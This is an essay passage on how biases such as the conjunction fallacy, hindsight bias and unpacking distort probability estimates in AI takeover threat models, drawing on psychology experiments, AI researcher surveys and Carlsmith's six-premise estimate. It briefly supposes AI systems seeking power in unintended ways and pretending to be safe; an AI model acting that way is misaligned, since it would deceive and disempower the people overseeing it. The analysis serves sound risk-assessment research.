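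The same participants read about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family, and did not show the effect. They estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans, and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists. The description may have been too weak, since people thought that only 36 of 100 people like James were artists, but that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists. Still, adding a detail does not always make a description seem more probable.

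The Linda result also helps explain why Hertwig and Gigerenzer found no errors when they asked for numbers. Their students estimated the number of bank tellers, feminists and feminist bank tellers one after another, so they could check each estimate against the others. Participants who answered only one question could not make that comparison.

Discussion seems to help too. For *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* (2010), Charness, Karni and Levin tested people alone and in groups of two or three. Small payments for correct answers reduced the error, and discussion reduced it sharply, especially in groups of three. They concluded that the fallacy may matter little for real economic decisions. The effect of discussion is encouraging for threat models that several people review, but these groups saw both statements about Linda. Reviewers who discuss only the story would miss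 that comparison.

### When a detail tells the reader something new

One can also argue that the forecasters understood the question and that those who read about Poland made no mistake. They had learned of a specific way relations could break down, and the other group may not have thought of it. People with different information can reasonably give different probabilities. On this view, the forecasters who said 0.14% were at fault, because they failed to imagine a cause that professionals should have thought of.

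Comparing separate groups cannot resolve this objection, because the groups had read different things. The comparison shows that the two averages are inconsistent, but not whether 0.14% was too low or 0.47% too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but that was likely under either estimate. The same doubt applies to Mr P., since a motive the reader had not thought of is a good reason to consider the killing more likely.

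The objection that an added detail reminds people of relevant facts fails when one person judges both statements. Students were asked which was more likely, a heart attack or a heart attack in a man over 55. They saw both options, so if the mention of age reminded them that older men have more heart attacks, it should have raised their estimate for both. Doctors made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 of them to rank how likely a patient was to have various symptoms, for example after a blood clot in the lung. When both options were on the list, an average of 91% of rankings placed an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom listed on its own. Of 62 doctors who were asked how they had understood the list, 60 had correctly assumed that a patient could have other symptoms as well.

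So a detail can inform and mislead readers at the same time. Suppose a reader gives permanent loss of control to AI a 1% chance, then reads the supply-chain story and gives it 3%. These estimates are inconsistent, because the story is only one way of losing control. If it describes a route the reader had overlooked, the estimate for loss of control should rise to at least 3%, and higher if there are other routes. If it adds nothing new, the estimate for the story should fall to 1% or less. Psychologists later developed support theory to describe how the judged probability of an event changes when someone spells out the ways it could happen.

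### Language models make the same mistake

Asking a language model how likely a story is may not help an analyst avoid the conjunction fallacy, because models can commit it too. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people with six models on the Linda problem. On average, people rated the bank teller 2.43 and the feminist bank teller 3.38. All six models made the same error, four of them by a wider margin than people. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, gave the bank teller an average of 2.46 and the feminist bank teller 4.72.

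Models that solve the familiar version of a problem may fail on a new one. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev, which chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original task. It chose wrongly in all 500 trials of an edited version, which still offered an occupation alone or the same occupation plus membership of an activist group. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found a similar weakness in eight models on probability puzzles. The models averaged 96% on standard exercises and 59% on counterintuitive ones. Their performance fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known puzzles, and by up to 34% when the question contained misleading hints.

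The opposite mistake is also possible. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed Linda's description to state that she is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. Although the description gives the answer and neither option is a conjunction, the paper printed the solution from o1, an older OpenAI model, as an example of "reasoning delirium". The Linda problem is therefore a poor test of whether a model can judge failure stories. It would be better to ask about a new story and its endpoint in separate conversations and check whether the two answers are consistent.

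### Burdensome details

Yudkowsky's *Conjunction Fallacy* ends by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. *Burdensome Details*, a second essay from 2007, says the forecasters in Istanbul should have noticed the word "and" and lowered their estimates. They should also have read the shorter question as asking about a break in relations for any reason, not for no reason. In Yudkowsky's view, every detail is a burden because it needs its own evidence, and fitting well with the rest of the story does not count as evidence. For example, he discusses a story about a nanotechnology war in which China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, and asks how the author could know that it would be China.

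Many details in AI stories are only illustrations. The agent in the running example manages supply chains, but it could just as well manage hospitals or a power grid. An author who means "some service that people cannot do without" is making a more probable claim and should say so, since readers cannot otherwise tell which details the estimate depends on. Without the supply chains, the story would be more likely to be true, but it would be duller and might well be less persuasive.

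It would be a mistake, though, to lower the probability given for an AI story simply because the story is detailed. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they pointed out that their results give no unbiased estimate of how common it is. Mentioning an invasion of Poland roughly tripled an estimate in 1982, but that doesn't justify dividing the probability of a detailed story by three. An author may have estimated each link separately and multiplied the results correctly before writing the story in vivid detail, in which case the detail didn't distort the estimate. The participants also didn't read stories about AI, so separate experiments and surveys are needed to learn whether stories and wording shift people's estimates of AI risk.

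## How imagining, explaining and listing outcomes changes their judged probability

Someone who writes a threat model imagines a catastrophe, explains how it came about and lists ways it could happen. Each activity can change how likely the catastrophe seems to the writer, even if the writer never commits the conjunction fallacy. The same activities can change how likely a good outcome seems to someone who writes only about AI turning out well.

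### Imagining an outcome

Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election, which had not yet taken place. Those who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning, although they had learned nothing new about the campaign. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game but did not change the number of wins they predicted.

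Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if it comes easily to mind. If that is right, an event that people struggle to picture should seem less likely after they try. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested this by telling students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and headaches, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about them. Students who tried to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than those who had only read about them.

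So months of imagining catastrophes may not make all of them seem more likely. An engineered epidemic is easy to picture because people have lived through epidemics and seen films about them. A slow transfer of authority to machines, with no decisive moment, is harder to picture, and a writer who keeps failing to do so may wrongly conclude it is improbable. A writer who has only imagined AI curing diseases may find any catastrophe hard to picture, but that difficulty is weak evidence about its probability.

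Imagination can also correct a judgment. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which people perceived the risks of the pandemic more accurately after imagining the consequences and receiving facts about the risk. Health agencies could supply those facts because they were counting infections, but nobody has a comparable count for AI takeovers.

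### Explaining an outcome as if it were true

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argued that they temporarily assume the possibility is true and consider how well it explains the evidence. While doing so, they look for different information, interpret the evidence differently and neglect other possibilities. Reasoning backward from a catastrophe requires the same assumption, which an author may hold for months.

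Explaining why an outcome might happen makes people think it more likely, whether the outcome is good or bad. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later do a particular thing, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. They judged the event more likely after explaining it, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

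To measure the effect, Hirt and Markman had students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a personality test, so the answers showed no link between taking risks and doing the job well. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others explained why they might make worse ones, and a control group did mathematics problems. Afterwards, the students estimated the true correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. The average estimate was 0.65 in the first group, −0.17 in the second and 0.32 in the control group. All three groups were about equally confident.

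These students wrote for a few minutes. Hirt and Markman describe an earlier experiment in which the added confidence lasted at least a week, but none of the studies they describe followed anyone through months of work on one story. The effect would probably grow with practice, although an author who spends months on a story also has more time to notice its weak points.

People also overestimate how predictable an outcome was once they believe it happened, an error known as hindsight bias. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a short account of the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four outcomes without learning how the war ended. Four other groups estimated the same chances from the same account, but each group's copy had an extra sentence that reported one of the outcomes as fact. For three of the groups,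 that sentence was false.

| Outcome | Average estimate without a reported outcome | Average estimate after a report that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, some about a riot or a patient in therapy. Telling participants that an outcome had happened raised its judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It raised the judged odds by a larger factor for outcomes that had seemed less likely.

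The reports also changed which facts students thought important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In one version of the experiment, students who believed that the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.8 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.1 among those who believed that the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, two people who write about AI could read the same company's safety report and disagree about whether the tests it skipped matter more than the tests it ran, because one has assumed a takeover and the other a good outcome.

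One of Fischhoff's explanations is that people who know the outcome reason backward from it and so overlook the ways things could have gone differently, just as someone who solves a maze from the exit misses the wrong turns. Fischhoff also allowed that some of the increase in judged probability might be justified, because learning who won a war can teach people something about similar wars. This justification doesn't apply to a catastrophe invented for a threat model, because it provides no evidence about the world.

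Knowing about the bias may not help much. When Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as though they did not know it, their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. The essay *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment about a city that had taken no precautions against a flood. People were told to find the city negligent if the flood had been more than 10% likely beforehand. Among those who did not know whether a flood had happened, 24% thought precautions were necessary. The city was found negligent by 57% of those who knew a flood had happened, and by 56% of a third group who knew this and had also been warned about hindsight bias.

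FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's experiments and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, from 2025, led its researchers to conclude that the original experiment has low replicability. Hindsight bias is probably real, since researchers have found it in many other settings, including medical diagnoses and labour disputes. But its size varies, so subtracting 10.8 points from the probabilities in a threat model would not reliably correct for it.

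### Explaining a failure on purpose

Some teams deliberately assume that a project has failed in order to improve its plan. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a meeting, held before a project begins, at which the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, and they take turns reading their reasons out. The project manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan. At one such meeting, a member who had been silent during a long planning session pointed out that the software would take hours to run on the laptops military planners used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

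Klein based the premortem on an experiment that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989. He wrote that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this overstates the result. People who treated the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

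Later experiments suggest that premortems help people find problems. In one that Collins describes, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that held a premortem found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the unexpected problems that had struck the real project the exercise was based on.

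Premortems also make people less confident. Collins reports that when 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak, imagining its failure reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) compared imagining failure with imagining success among 53 students considering a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Imagining failure lowered confidence in the plan, but imagining success made no clear difference compared with an unrelated task, possibly because the students already expected the plan to work.

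Lowering people's confidence improves their judgment only if they were overconfident. A developer who has written only success stories about its safety plan would probably benefit from a premortem. But someone who has spent months writing about how the same plan fails has in effect been doing one already, and another would tend to push their estimate further in the same direction. The number of reasons a team can list also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. If assuming that AI will cause a catastrophe helps a team think of thirteen causes instead of ten, the team has three more problems to work on, but a catastrophe is no more likely than before.

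The list of causes may itself be skewed. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) found that people who explained their own imagined failures tended to blame bad luck and other factors outside their control rather than their own skill or effort. An AI developer might likewise blame a reckless competitor and overlook flaws in its own tests. Teams may also identify a problem without fixing it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that came up with an average of 17.8 reasons why their games might fail. Excessive complexity was among the main reasons, but few teams simplified their games.

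### Listing the ways an outcome could happen

Koehler later worked with Amos Tversky on how people judge an event when someone spells out the ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that people see for it. They judge its probability by comparing its support with the support for the alternative:

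judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Suppose that A can happen in only two ways, A₁ and A₂, which exclude each other. The theory holds that unpacking A into these two can add support but cannot remove any:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

A list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make them take familiar ones more seriously. Both effects may help explain why the Istanbul forecasters gave a break in relations a higher probability when the question mentioned an invasion.

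In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford undergraduates estimated the chance that a person who had recently died in the United States had died of natural causes. The average was 58%. When asked about separate causes, students gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. For unnatural causes, the average was 32% for the whole category, but the estimates for its parts added up to 53%. More than nine in ten deaths in the United States have natural causes, so listing separate causes made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes less accurate. Support theory predicts which way a list will move a judgment, but not whether the judgment will become more accurate.

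The theory also predicts that people who consider several alternatives one at a time will give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose exactly one of four outcomes must happen, and each has a support of 1 when considered separately. People judging one outcome think of the other three as "anything else", which might have a support of only 1.5 instead of 3. They then give each outcome a probability of 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%, and the four add up to 160%.

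In one set of exercises in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for the future of Canada, some of which had Quebec leaving the country. The scenarios excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the experts had considered them in detail, the total was higher. The excess was larger among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. The foxes were apparently open-minded enough to find some merit in every scenario.

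Dividing all the probabilities by their total makes them add up to one, but it does not correct for a list that is more detailed on one side. Suppose catastrophe and a good outcome each have a support of 2.5 when described briefly and 5 when unpacked into five routes. Someone comparing the two short descriptions will give catastrophe a probability of 50%. An author who unpacks only the catastrophe will give it 5/7.5, or 67%, and an author who unpacks only the good outcome will give catastrophe 2.5/7.5, or 33%. Two honest people could therefore start from the same evidence and reach estimates that differ by a factor of two. Relatedly, studies of pruned fault trees have found that people overlook the causes that a diagram leaves out.

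Lists can also make an event seem less likely. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, asked some people how likely it was that disease had caused a death. They asked others about death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease", and this group gave lower estimates, even though both descriptions cover the same deaths. Support theory in its original form does not allow this. People probably concentrated on the three named diseases, which kill relatively few people, and gave too little thought to heart disease and cancer.

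A writer who wants to show that AI could cause a catastrophe might therefore do better to say so in general terms than to list three exotic weapons "or any other means". The list may also mislead the writer, who could end up underestimating ordinary routes after spending months on far-fetched ones. Likewise, an optimist who says that things will go well if every government agrees to a ban, if researchers find a perfect test for deception, or if something else turns up makes a good outcome sound less likely than it may be.

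### Explaining a different outcome

Explaining a second outcome often reduces these effects, while warnings do little. Some of Hirt and Markman's students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters and then why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might not matter. Whichever two explanations they wrote, and in either order, they estimated the correlation at 0.26 to 0.33, close to the control group's 0.32.

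A further experiment, with 115 baseball fans in early summer 1993, showed when the remedy fails. The fans read about the seven teams in one National League division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Some first explained how the Expos might win, and some of those then explained how another team might win.

| Wins explained beforehand | Average chance given to the Expos |
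|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that nobody expected to win. Explaining a Marlins victory had almost no effect, perhaps because people found it hard to do and took that as a sign that the Expos had no serious rivals. Fans who explained a win by a plausible rival, the Cardinals or the Cubs, also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although nobody had asked them to explain a Phillies win. The Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

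Anyone writing a catastrophe story should therefore pick an alternative that could easily happen. In the supply-chain story, a customer might keep enough trained staff to run the warehouses by hand, notice that the agent is placing strange orders, and switch it off. Explaining how every government might ban AI next month would probably be as useless as explaining a Marlins victory. Someone who writes only about success should likewise explain a failure that the company's own engineers worry about, rather than one from a film about killer robots.

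Removing the bias may not even require explaining the opposite outcome. In an experiment with 548 students and two invented football teams, explaining a narrow win and then a large win by the same team removed the bias just as well as explaining a win by each team. These students' recall still favoured the team they had written about, compared with that of students who had explained nothing, but their predictions no longer leaned towards that team. In Tetlock's results, by contrast, considering more scenarios made the probabilities worse. His experts could raise the probability of one scenario without lowering another's, whereas the students placed the game on a single scale, so raising one team's chances lowered the other's. An author who has written several stories should therefore estimate their probabilities together, with an entry for everything else, and make the total 100%.

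Explaining an alternative only brings people back to roughly the estimate they would have given without explaining anything, and that estimate may also be wrong. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet they ranked the Phillies slightly higher on average. If they also gave the Phillies at least 46%, that left at most 8% for the other five teams, four of which they considered fairly plausible winners. Explaining an Expos victory had less effect on fans who knew more about baseball, so AI specialists may be less swayed by their own stories than students would be, although they have no equivalent of past seasons to learn from.

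## Wording and story effects in estimates of AI risk

Most of the people in these experiments were students, and few of the questions concerned AI. The best evidence about AI comes from a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 results, the latest published, from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so the estimates are dated, but comparing the answers to different wordings is still informative.

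### A narrower question with a higher answer

AI Impacts gave each researcher one of three questions at random, partly to see how much the wording mattered. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed in the cause they mentioned, and one added a deadline. The 2024 preprint of the paper gives these results:

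| Cause or deadline in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| "future AI advances" | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

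Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more probable than the broader outcome. Yet researchers gave it higher estimates in both years. The Istanbul forecasters, who also saw only one question each, were inconsistent in the same way.

The medians make the effect look larger than it is. In 2023, 47% of the researchers who answered the broad question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who answered the question about control. Almost nobody chose a number between 5% and 10%, so the median doubled when that share went from just under half to just over half. The mean was only a fifth higher for the question about control. That difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but it is much smaller than the tripling in Istanbul.

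Adding a deadline instead lowered the mean slightly, and only 41% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. The phrase "inability to control" suggests a cause, as the invasion of Poland did, whereas a deadline only narrows the question.

There are possible explanations other than the conjunction fallacy. The question about control may have reminded some researchers of a danger they had overlooked. The phrase "future advanced AI systems" assumes that such systems will exist, so a researcher who doubts that anyone will build them might have given a probability conditional on their being built. Losing control of AI also sounds a lot like disempowerment, so the question may have led researchers to think less about literal extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability researchers assigned to extinction itself, and that "extinction"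 and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind.

The survey cannot separate these explanations because no researcher answered more than one of the three questions. The effect barely weakens AI Impacts' main conclusion, that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of something like extinction, because every version of the question supports it. The effect matters more when someone quotes the 10% as the risk from loss of control and the 5% as the total risk from AI.

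Every researcher also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the worst category received a mean of 9%, well below the 14% to 19% that researchers gave when asked only about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, it should have received more, because it is broader and the question assumes that very capable AI will exist. Support theory could explain this, because the five-part question spells out the good outcomes, while a question about extinction leaves them as "anything else". But the gap was much smaller in 2022, when the means were 14% and 15.7%, so the format probably explains only part of the difference.

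### Dates that do not fit together

The researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach human level are even less consistent. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close.

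| Survey | 50% chance of automating every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. In a threat model that begins "once AI can do all human work", that point can therefore seem decades nearer or further away, depending on whether the author refers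 to tasks or occupations.

Estimates also depend on the format of the answer. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines that can do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the chance that such machines would be possible within 10, 20 or 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. The second format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reports that combining the answers by median has a high impact on the result, but with very low confidence that this is an improvement.

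### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, got very different estimates of the risk of human extinction from members of the public when it changed how they could answer. When people gave a percentage, their median estimate was 5%. When they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

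A person who has only a vague sense that extinction is very unlikely may pick whatever number seems small in context. On a scale from 0 to 100, 5% seems small, but the same probability, written as 1 in 20, seems enormous next to the odds of being killed by lightning. If so, neither the 5% nor the 1 in 15 million measures much of anything, since the lightning example may have lowered answers just as the percentage scale raised them.

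The institute also changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. To separate their effects, it could ask one group for percentages after mentioning that lightning kills 0.0003% of people, and another for odds after mentioning that a die has a 1-in-6 chance of landing on a six. If the examples matter more than the format, people who read about the die should give much higher estimates of extinction risk than people who read about lightning.

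Some people have concluded that the AI researchers' 5% may also be an artefact, but AI Impacts doubts it. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, yet many researchers gave 10% or more. AI Impacts also says that, to its knowledge, the effect has been observed only once. The rounding argument is only partly convincing, because a person with a vague feeling has no exact figure to round. A better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who had not. If the estimates came from a careless use of percentages, further thought should have lowered them, although people who are worried about AI may also think about it more.

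The institute's staff had not expected such a large effect. In a discussion titled *Are the high risk estimates of AI extinction merely an anchoring bias artifact?*, one employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably mattered less in the institute's forecasting tournament, because most of the experts there already had considered views and the superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests, were used to working with probabilities. That seems plausible, but testing it would require giving experts both formats.

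The experts and superforecasters would still disagree even if the format didn't affect their answers. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

### What stories and headlines do to concern

In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia read a short story about harm from AI and rated their concern about AI risks before and after. The stories covered biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version about a single victim and another that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem.

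Concern rose after every story, and rose more after the stories about a single victim. Participants also found those stories more vivid, and in a statistical analysis the difference in vividness accounted for the difference in concern. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others drew on real news reports.

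These results don't show that the stories made people think a catastrophe was more likely. The researchers measured concern, which can rise because an event seems likelier, because it seems worse, or because it is harder to ignore after reading about a victim. Grace and colleagues note a similar ambiguity in their own results, since researchers who say that a scenario deserves extreme concern may mean that it would be disastrous, that it is likely, or both. Most of the stories also described harms that already happen, and none described AI systems taking control from people.

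Someone can become more worried about AI harms short of extinction without changing their mind about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in mid-2026 the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%. In 2022, superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI far below the experts' figure. The surveys took place four years apart, but expecting a great deal of harm from AI is consistent with seeing very little chance of extinction.

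The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that came closer to testing the effect of catastrophe stories. Political scientists in Zurich ran them with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to find out whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI.

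In one study, headlines about AI catastrophes made participants more afraid of such scenarios, but they still worried much more about biased decisions and job losses. The increase in fear matters for threat models because headlines contain hardly any detail. If a long takeover story makes readers more afraid, the reason may simply be that it mentions a takeover, and the carefully worked-out steps may add nothing to the fear.

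### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the amount of detail in an AI takeover story and measures how likely readers then think a takeover is. The result is hard to predict. Supporting details made events seem more likely in laboratory experiments, but a sceptical reader can object to each step of a takeover story, so a longer story could make a takeover seem less likely.

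Researchers could try out such an experiment cheaply on language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' broad question to 241 of them. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers. But Kauk used only one wording, and the prompt described four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples, which the researchers' question did not. If listing causes raises models' estimates as it often raises people's, the list may help explain why the models' median was twice the researchers'. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models are probably repeating published estimates to some extent, and an experiment on how wording affects readers would still need human participants.

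The supply-chain story would do as material. The experimenters could assign participants at random to five groups:

- one reads no story;
- one reads the five links of the story in a plain sentence each;
- one reads the same links with causes added, such as a rival's imminent release that leads the developer to cut testing short;
- one reads the same links with details that explain nothing, such as the location of the data centre, at the same length as the added causes;
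- one reads an equally detailed story in which customers notice a problem and switch the agent off.

Everyone would then estimate the chance that people permanently lose control to AI in any way by 2100. Those who had read a takeover story would also estimate the chance that events would unfold as the story described.

If the group with added causes gave higher estimates than the group with the plain links, the causes would have made the difference, but perhaps by telling readers something they did not know. To make that less likely, the experimenters could first give all five groups the same fact sheet on competition between developers and how companies come to depend on software. Anyone who rated the story as more probable than loss of control by any route would have made an outright error. If estimates in the group that read about the agent being switched off fell as far as the others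 rose, stories would be making whichever ending they describe seem more likely, and a public that reads mostly reassuring stories would underestimate the risk.

Such an experiment would need a large sample because people's estimates vary widely. In the 2023 survey, answers to the broad question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. An experiment would therefore need about 920 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of three points. That is roughly the gap between the mean answers to the broad question and the question about control. Five groups would require about 4,600 people, less than half the number who took part in the Zurich experiments.

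## Multiplying conditional probabilities forward, and how that can go wrong

An author can estimate the probability of each step in a story, conditional on the earlier ones, starting from the present, and multiply the estimates using the chain rule, rather than rely on how convincing the story feels. The accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

### Carlsmith's six premises

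Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the best-known calculation of this kind, which estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The report considers only systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion.

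| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Probability that all premises so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
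| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically lowers the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5%. The two 40% figures, for the third and fifth premises, lower it the most. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and thought only systems with particular incentives would pretend to be safe. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so a failure on that scale would still fall far short of disempowering everyone.

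In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not publish new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress cannot explain the whole increase. Even if the first two premises were certain, multiplying his original figures for the other four would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later premise, or about scenarios that the six premises leave out.

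At least ten reviewers assigned their own probabilities to the premises, and their overall estimates ranged from well under 1% to well over 50%. As in the supply-chain story, modest disagreements about each step can produce a range that wide. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for all six premises, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

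### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of getting through each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

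In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this forecast to illustrate how splitting an event into stages and multiplying their probabilities can produce a falsely low estimate. He accepted that a low estimate might have been reasonable in 2015, but he objected to what Silver's figures implied for a candidate who had already won four times. He blamed such errors on three habits.

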